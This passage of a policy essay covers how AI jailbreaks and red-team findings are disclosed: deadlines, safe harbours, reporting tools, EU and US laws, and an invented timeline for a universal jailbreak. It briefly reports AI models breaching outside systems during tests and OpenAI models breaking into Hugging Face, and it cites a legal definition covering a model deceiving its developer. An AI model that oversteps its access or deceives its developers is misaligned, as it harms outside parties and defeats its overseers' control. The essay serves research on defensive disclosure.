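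Two international standards describe the maker's side of the process, but neither sets a deadline in days. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018), confirmed without changes in May 2024, covers how a company receives reports and announces remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers the company's internal work between those two steps.

ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 address the companies that make products, which leaves out AI institutes and lone researchers, though revisions may include them. The planned revision of 29147, which ISO/IEC registered in October 2025, would apply to anyone who practises vulnerability disclosure. A working draft of the new 30111 covers anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities.

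### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

In the early 1990s, finders usually reported flaws privately to the maker or to CERT/CC, and often heard nothing more. Many lost patience and began posting everything they found, including working attacks, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice they called full disclosure. It forced makers to respond and let administrators protect themselves, but attackers received the same information on the same day.

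The deadline was a compromise between these practices. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Some critics thought this was still too slow. According to Government Technology, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training body, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days" but also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

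CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day limit. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw, the threat is especially serious, or the fix requires changing an established technical standard. It also negotiates with makers who need a different date.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, started in 2014 and gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. It soon published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies had not fixed in time. After the resulting controversy, Google added a 14-day grace period for makers with a patch already scheduled (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). Another change gave users 30 days to install a patch before Project Zero released the technical details (The Record,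 2021).

In July 2025 Project Zero kept this "90+30" rule and began a trial of early notices. The team said that within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the maker's name, the affected product, the report date and the deadline, but not the technical details (Willis, 2025). Customers therefore learn that a report is open, and anyone can see whether the maker meets the deadline.

Deadlines are now getting shorter because of AI. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic explained that models can help makers write fixes faster, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. It reported that it was already seeing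 more of these rediscoveries.

The new limits cover flaws that Anthropic finds in other companies' software, but not flaws in Claude. A deadline puts pressure on a software maker only if the finder is willing to enforce it. Anthropic disclosed that some of its serious reports had passed the old 90-day limit without publication, and it gave those makers another 30 days.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm VulnCheck grants no extensions and refuses to join any programme that prohibits publication. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, adopted in August 2026 applies a deadline to AI models themselves.

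| Who sets the deadline | Usual limit | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a fix that arrives in time | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for other makers' software, from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for the rest | 7 days |
| Transluce, for serious flaws in public AI systems | 60 days | No separate limit |
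| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days |

### Protecting the people who test

Permission to publish does little to help researchers who can lose their accounts or be sued for running the test at all. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, citing account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The researchers drew this evidence from their own circle and acknowledged that it left out people who had been too worried to start.

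"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that labs make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would not sue good-faith researchers under US computer-misuse or copyright law, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also avoid suspending their accounts. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, and would be responsible for any misuse of the access they approved. A lab that rejected outside vetting could instead offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

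In return, researchers would test only the systems a lab had opened to them, report flaws promptly and leave other people's data alone. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, "usually 90 days". The proposal's most important condition is that the lab can't be the only judge of who acted in good faith. Otherwise, a lab could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. Even a well-drafted promise would stop only the lab's own lawsuits, because a company can't grant immunity from prosecution.

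### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Makers and finders can usually agree on whether ordinary software has a flaw, but they often can't agree about an AI model, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, where one missed message matters little but a reliable way to get any message through is worth reporting. Claims of bias are even harder to settle, since the finder may have chosen unrepresentative examples, and the maker may reject a sound report by disputing the statistics.

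They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The maker would set these out in an extended model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works. The finder would submit sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the maker rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the maker's confidential data without sharing it with the finder. Software would rerun accepted examples on later versions of the model, a check the researcher in the "resolved" dispute had to do by hand.

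A lab could avoid much of this by writing a vague model card. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule, which would bring a widespread use of the model into scope even if the maker had never listed it. They also wanted a live trial, and one took place at DEF CON in August 2024. Participants received detailed model cards and filed statistical reports, and an independent panel settled disputes.

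The panel would also help with jailbreaks. In the hypothetical case, it could decide whether the lab's partial fix counts as a repair. A rule about fixes and deadlines can't work unless someone other than the lab makes that decision.

### One report for several labs

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder usually has to contact each lab separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors.

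In a comparison of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by labs, security bodies and public databases, the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organizations and three accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had already published or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed to know this to set priorities.

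FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool that they designed to connect these systems, without replacing them, and developed with comments from 49 experts. It builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, from which it takes a broad definition of a flaw that covers safety problems and other unwanted effects as well as security holes. The form works as follows:

- It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of that material go to specialist authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime.
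- It then shows only the questions that fit the case. Six are compulsory, and a finder who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30.
- It produces a report that both people and software can read. The finder can download it and send it privately, or choose from dozens of labs, agencies and databases and have the tool deliver it.

The tool doesn't store reports by default, so it doesn't create another collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal. It also sets no deadline, so the finder still has to choose a date and get several companies to respect it.

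*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends coordination centres that forward each report to everyone who has subscribed to a relevant tag. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency to anything that affects cybersecurity. The paper also recommends standard report templates, rules of engagement for testers, and safe harbours for people who follow those rules.

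An episode in 2026 shows what happens without such a centre. In late July, the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular regarded all the breaches as one issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs disclosed them separately, up to seven weeks apart, with Google last. Each lab chose its own date, and the public could not see the whole problem until the last one had published.

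### What the labs have adopted

Labs have adopted parts of the safe-harbour proposal. OpenAI extended its protections to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed deliberate stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise, according to AI Snake Oil's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. Stanford HAI reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

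In January, the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith AI researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The promise covers only that company's own systems, so someone who wants to try one jailbreak on three labs' models needs the promise from all three. According to CyberScoop, the statement builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research.

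Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform, but its May 2026 terms still reserve "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. The safe-harbour proposal had criticized that exact wording two years earlier. The terms support a researcher's right to publish in principle, but they forbid disclosure until Anthropic confirms in writing and set no deadline for doing so. They do let researchers report similar flaws to other companies, which is useful when several labs share a weakness.

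Those terms also exclude jailbreaks, which Anthropic accepts by email. After Claude Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Researchers have more places to send a report than in 2024, but little more control over what happens to it afterwards.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commented on FLARE-AI while its designers were building it, and several of the organizations the designers consulted have agreed to receive its reports. CERT/CC, Hugging Face and the research body MITRE worked on the delivery system. Helping to design a form commits a lab to much less than accepting a publication deadline does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised in its published terms that a finder may describe a jailbreak after a set number of days.

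Smaller companies are further behind. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognized AI vulnerabilities. Companies that build models were the most likely to do so, while many that build applications on those models had generic documents that didn't mention AI.

### When the finder works for a lab or a government

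A deadline in a finder's policy describes how the finder intends to behave. It creates no legal right to publish, so a non-disclosure agreement normally overrides it. Transluce accepts this, and says in its policy that it will follow the spirit of its rules as far as any binding agreement allows. CERT/CC advises finders to check whether a reporting programme involves such an agreement, and what it would mean legally, before they send anything.

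A contractor can keep a right to publish by writing it into the contract. The clause might allow a summary 90 days after the report, once the lab has had two weeks to mark its trade secrets. VulnCheck can refuse work that doesn't let it publish because it tests products anyone can obtain, but a firm that needs an unreleased model with its safeguards off has much less bargaining power.

If the contract doesn't let the tester publish after a deadline, the tester may have to wait until someone else independently discovers and publishes the same finding. Non-disclosure agreements usually stop covering information once it is public, so the tester may then be free to discuss what was published. The tester still can't add details learned only through the lab's private access.

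Government employees have even less freedom. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. The Trade Secrets Act adds criminal penalties for revealing a company's secrets. Officials with access to classified information usually promise to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he published in breach of that promise, although the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information.

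US whistleblower law protects federal employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but a public disclosure loses that protection if the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. An employee who warned the public about a universal jailbreak could lose protection, depending on how a court read those exceptions.

UK AISI's staff are civil servants and come under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act covers damaging disclosures about defence and disclosures likely to lead to a crime, which could include details of a working jailbreak. It contains no public-interest defence. British employment law voids contract terms that gag whistleblowers, but it doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself an offence.

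For official testers, then, the institution has to set the deadline. A government institute could announce that it will publish a summary of every serious flaw after 90 days and put that condition in its agreements with labs. CERT/CC, which is part of a research centre sponsored by the US Defense Department, has kept its 45-day rule since 2000, which is some evidence that this can work. But its staff are not civil servants, and it mostly handles flaws found by others. Ministers or a White House could also suspend an institute's policy as quickly as officials reportedly paused CAISI's reports in June 2026.

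### Publishing for credit

Labs have reason to suspect that finders publish for their own benefit. A well-known jailbreak can lead to a job, an academic paper or customers for a security company. Cathedral was selling security tools when it publicized its intrusion at Anthropic. A finder who wants attention may exaggerate the danger, refuse a reasonable extension, or release a working attack when a description would be enough.

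Coordinated disclosure rewards finders with credit, which can encourage them to wait. CERT/CC names the finder unless they ask it not to, so someone who waits 45 days still gets the recognition. A finder who expects neither credit nor publication has less reason to report the flaw and could sell the method instead. The finder's motive also doesn't affect whether the flaw exists. In 2023, Google's researchers had an obvious competitive interest when they found that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of its training data, but they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

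This addresses the complaint about finders' motives better than the complaint that they publish too much. A finder who earns attention from a dramatic demonstration still has a reason to publish more than the public needs. Rules about what to publish can limit that. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security flaws with a 60-day deadline, but reserves the right to withhold details that would help someone make weapons. It may also withhold some attack prompts to test whether a fix works on examples the lab hasn't seen. For model behaviour such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to warn the lab, because there may be no quick fix and publicity may help people choose a safer product.

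Transluce still decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish. An outside coordinator could review that decision, just as an independent panel could review a lab's rejection of a report, but a finder who hasn't signed an agreement could ignore either reviewer.

### The invented case under a 90-day rule

Suppose the institute has a public 90-day policy and its agreement with the lab allows it. On day 0 it reports the universal jailbreak to all three companies and to a coordinator, who sets one publication date for all of them. The rivals can start work the same day, and no company has to admit a failure to a competitor, because the institute delivers the news.

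If the institute follows Project Zero's practice, it names the rivals' products in a short notice by about day 7. It can add the first lab's model when that goes on sale on day 20. Buyers then know that a serious report is open and that the deadline is 70 days away, which they would not have learned under strict lab or government control. Attackers can also read the notice and learn that three products are worth attacking, though not how to attack them.

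On day 35 the first lab has only a partial fix. Under the 90+30 rule, a complete fix that day would move publication up to day 65. The lab therefore has a reason to call its repair unfinished if it wants more time, or complete if it wants the case closed. The institute can check by testing the model with new questions. Even if the fix holds, the coordinator should probably wait until day 90 unless both rivals have also finished, because publishing earlier would harm the rivals' customers.

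The independent group makes the same discovery on day 50. If it reports only to the first lab and starts its own 90 days, its deadline falls on day 140. A coordinator who knows about both reports can ask the group to accept the original day-90 deadline and share the credit. The coordinator could also argue for an earlier date, because the second discovery suggests that the secret won't last. CERT/CC's ordinary limit would have expired on day 45, ten days after the partial fix. Anthropic's new limit for serious software flaws would have expired on day 30, before the lab had any fix.

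On day 90 the institute publishes the names of the three products, the dates on which each company responded, the scores and a general description of the weakness. If one company has still done nothing, the notice also warns its customers and embarrasses its managers. The institute would be wise to leave out the prompts, since they could still work on that company's model. The independent group can publish on the same day under its own name. If ministers stop the institute's report on day 89, the group's report may be the only one the public sees.

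## The case for dividing the findings by law

An institute's 90-day deadline is only its own policy, so ministers can stop its report on day 89. A statute is harder to suspend, so some people want legislatures to decide who gets the findings. They think the lab, the government and the finder each have a good claim to only part of a finding. The law would specify which parts go to a regulator, which to other labs and which to the public, and by what date.

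Supporters of dividing the findings by law mainly argue that the public bears the risk. If a jailbreak helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will never have used the model, and none will have signed the testing contract, which protects the lab and the tester because they negotiated it. Under a 1986 US law, people who live near a chemical plant can look up what it releases without having to own the measurements.

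A law can also settle the terms before anyone knows whose product will fail. Once a lab or ministry has an embarrassing result, it can usually find a security reason to delay publishing it. A party that owns both the scores and the attack method will be tempted to withhold both, although only the method would help an attacker much.

### The European Union

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to attack those models as part of their testing, document the results and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A law passed in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these dates unchanged, according to the National Law Review.

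The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman said the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

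Most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives each audience a different share of the findings:

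- The AI Office gets the most. By the time a model goes on sale, the lab must submit a Model Report with all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside testers, as far as confidentiality duties allow. The lab may redact the report only where national-security law requires it. If the lab is acting in good faith, it may send an interim version and finish up to 15 business days later.
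- Independent evaluators keep some control of their work. The lab must use them unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the lab has searched and found nobody qualified. It may not store or analyse what they send to the model without their permission.
- The public gets a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. The lab may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

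The code also limits how long a lab can delay an evaluator's publication. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and may not retaliate for publication against evaluators who follow the lab's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance if publication would materially increase the risk. A lab could probably invoke that exception for most universal jailbreaks.

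OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted this limit by signing, but their bug-bounty terms contain no similar limit. This may not be inconsistent, because the limit protects evaluators selected by the lab, and bounty hunters may not qualify. Even so, both companies have conceded that a fixed limit on secrecy can work for flaws in their own models.

The rules are weaker for models that a lab has not released. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing, so it is unclear whether the reporting duties applied to them. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in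 from a company's blog post. The code partly fills this gap because its signatories promise to assess risks during development too.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and anything that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

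Unlike the European code, SB 53 does not require the developer to send that full version to the state. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessed catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must also report each "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents with the companies' names removed.

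SB 53 counts an event as a critical safety incident only if someone has already been harmed, or if a model has deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak that a red team finds before anyone has misused it meets neither condition, so the 15-day reporting deadline does not apply.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so. The law doesn't protect employees who tell a newspaper. The California Legislature's analysis of late changes to the bill shows that lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, which leaves out many red teamers. They also made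 the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A previous draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, and this clause could matter more for joint testing with the government. If CAISI's agreement with a lab forbids disclosing a result, the lab could argue that California can't make it publish that result. The agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether such a conflict exists.

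New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they reasonably believe one has happened. As in California, the reports are confidential, and the first anonymized yearly summary is due in 2028. The final version omits whistleblower protection and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

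New York's law could become the stronger one in two respects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further publication requirements without going back to the legislature. The act's list of exceptions also doesn't include federal contracts.

### Fixed clocks in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, has a simpler and faster timetable. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to report in three stages:

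1. Within 24 hours it sends an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team.
2. Within 72 hours it describes the general nature of the flaw and what users can do about it.
3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it files a final report.

The maker must also tell affected users. The three stages allow for how little a maker knows on the first day, but the maker cannot negotiate the deadlines. Dozens of security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that governments would build up a store of unrepaired flaws that spies could use or thieves could steal. The law partly addresses this concern, because neither of the first two reports has to include a working attack.

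It is doubtful whether this Act covers a jailbreak of a model on a lab's own servers, and its timetable starts only when someone is already exploiting the flaw. A law on red-team findings could still use a similar timetable.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Enforceable since August 2026 | The full Model Report by release, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | A summary where necessary |
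| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since September 2026 | Exploited flaws within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | A warning to affected users |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incidents within 15 days, and internal-use summaries each quarter | Summaries at release, and anonymized yearly figures from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours, and internal-use summaries each quarter | Summaries at release, and anonymized yearly figures from 2028 |

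None of these laws requires anyone to tell a rival lab that its model has the same flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component.

### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation had the same gap in 1974. On 1 December that year, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots about it, but nobody had passed the warning to TWA's pilots.

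In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports. NASA has run the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong. At least two analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They report urgent hazards directly to the FAA and others who can act on them. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter, and removes identifying details from the rest. Many of the reports then go into a database that anyone can search.

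The date stamp proves that the person reported in time. The FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for a violation if they reported it within ten days, it was not deliberate, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record that the violation took place. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

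The system has collected well over a million reports. Because they are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often a type of error happens. They also don't help passengers choose an airline. Accidents in the United States go through a separate and much less forgiving process, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline. Aviation therefore has confidential reports for learning and public ones for accountability.

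AI labs could copy much of this. A body with no power to fine them could collect accounts of failed safeguards, remove the names and send the lessons to every lab. California and New York have adopted the anonymized summary but not the neutral collector, because labs report to state offices and can be penalized for reporting late. The states' yearly summaries will also come too slowly to warn anyone about a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

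The comparison fails in two ways. A pilot's account of a confusing approach can't help anyone crash a plane, but an account of a jailbreak may help someone repeat it, so an AI database would need a restricted section. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. The experts who drafted the European code expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under its strictest duties, and their rivals could often guess which one a report described.

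### Proposals in the United States

Several recent American proposals would change who tests models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access, because no explicit public criteria exist.

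This would provide a second check on the government's judgement without publishing anything classified. At least one candidate, the Software Engineering Institute, has long experience of giving different people different parts of a finding, because it is home to CERT/CC.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which the labs would not see in advance.

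Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted most of the watchdog's board members to be independent and hoped it would be running before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would oversee the watchdog. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also support outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

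Hassabis does not say who would receive the results, or whether one lab would be told about a flaw found in another's model. His essay only encourages labs to publish technical details of their models. FINRA's free public database of brokers' disciplinary records is a precedent for going further.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a covered model without taking part. The department would use what it learned to draft a plan for permanent oversight and send it to Congress. An earlier bipartisan bill, from December 2024, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Compulsory testing would give officials more findings, but lawmakers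 would still have to specify in law who else may see them.

### An illustrative schedule

A law dividing the findings might look like the schedule below. The schedule takes its 24-hour and 72-hour steps from the Cyber Resilience Act, its sample of transcripts from the European code, its duty to explain redactions from California law, and its 90-day deadline from Project Zero. The other dates are guesses that a legislature would need to test.

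| Finding | Affected labs | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack method | A warning within 24 hours and working details within 72 | A warning within 24 hours and a general description within 72 | A general description after 90 days, or 14 days after a second independent discovery if that is sooner |
| Prompts and transcripts | Within 72 hours, to the lab whose model produced them | A random sample, and more on request | Harmless examples only |
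| Test questions | Nothing while they are in use | A sealed copy | Harmless ones, once testers retire them |
| Scores | Once the tester has checked them | The same day | On release day, or after 30 days if the model is already on sale |
| Severity judgement | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, with the lab's own rating if it disagrees | With the scores |
| Written report | A draft, with ten business days to mark secrets | The full text within 30 days | The tester's summary within 45 days, with every cut explained |
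| Fix | A general remedy within 72 hours of its working, to every lab with the flaw | The date and the retest result | The date and the retest result, with the general description |

The regulator would get a description of the attack method rather than a working copy, which would make its files less useful to a spy or thief. Genuine weapons secrets would stay out of the public findings.

The invented case shows how much this would add to present law. Suppose the lab sells its models in California and Europe and has signed the European code. The discovery on day 0 has harmed nobody, so it triggers no incident-reporting deadline in either place, and no law requires anyone to warn the two rivals. On day 20 the lab should include the result in its Model Report, though it could send an interim version and leave the test results until about day 41. California requires a public summary on day 20,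 but the lab might redact the flaw on cybersecurity grounds. The independent group that makes the same discovery on day 50 is not an evaluator the lab has chosen, so the code's promise not to retaliate probably doesn't protect it.

Under the schedule, all three labs and the regulator have a warning by day 1, and the labs have the method by day 3. The schedule doesn't stop the lab from launching on day 20, but on that day buyers learn that a known attack gets harmful answers to 70 of 100 test questions, and attackers can read the same figure. The lab might well decide to wait fifteen days for its partial fix, and that delay could protect more people than anything else in the schedule. On day 30 the public gets the corresponding scores for the rivals' models, which have been on sale all along.

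When the lab reports on day 35 that harmful answers have fallen to 8 in 100, the tester tries a hundred new questions. If the fix holds, the rivals have the general remedy by day 38. The second discovery, on day 50, moves the public description up from day 90 to day 64, so a rival still working on its repair has two weeks' notice.

### Objections

Critics of this approach expect the public's share of the findings to become worthless. A company's lawyers can write a summary that satisfies the statute without informing the reader, and current laws make this easy. The European code requires a public summary only where necessary, and California lets the developer decide initially what to redact.

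A legislature could specify what the summary must contain. A lab would find it hard to write an empty one if it had to state how many harmful requests succeeded, on what date, and whether the flaw is still open. A regulator that holds the full report can also compare it with the public version, and California already bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the regulator needs enough staff to make the comparison. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the experts who drafted the code had called for 100. With so few people, the AI Office may read most reports only after something has gone wrong.

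Another complaint is that statutes go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but the code's drafters warned that it could cover hundreds within a few years. A jailbreak that matters today may also be a type of flaw that no drafter imagined.

It makes sense to keep technical definitions out of the statute, because the definition of a dangerous model should change much more often than the rules on who receives a finding and how quickly. The code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year. But officials who can tighten a rule without a vote may be able to loosen it the same way, so at least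 the publication dates belong in the statute.

The hardest problem is that governments disagree. A report on the same incident could be due within 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California and 2 to 15 days in Brussels. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises the concern that, under Hassabis's plan, China may ignore any body the United States sets up.

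Different deadlines are a minor problem, since a lab can prepare one report and send it everywhere by the earliest date. California and New York also let their officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. Secrecy laws are harder to reconcile. The European code allows a lab to redact its Model Report where its own country's national-security law requires it. If the US government classified the method and the severity judgement on day 0, an American lab could lawfully leave both out of its report to European officials, who would then have to find the flaw themselves.

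## Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Any publication date, whether set by statute or by a finder's own policy, depends on a prediction about harm. Publishing a finding can prevent harm by pushing the maker to fix the flaw sooner and by warning the people who use the product. It can also cause harm by teaching attackers something they didn't know. People disagree about which effect is larger for a given finding on a given date. Someone can therefore favour publishing a model's scores on release day and still want to keep the attack that produced them secret for years.

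Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have decades of reports and patches to count.

### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

The best-known study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after public disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment.

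Comparisons like this are tricky because finders choose which flaws to report privately. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the study's data from 2001 to 2003 and found that, on a simple count, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer. According to the blog, this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% in a later version.

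That conclusion looks unreliable. In the type of regression the blog used, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and by the blog's arithmetic the average coefficient for private reports is positive. The blog contains either a reversed label or a misreading of the effect's direction, so it can't count as confirmation of Arora and colleagues' finding.

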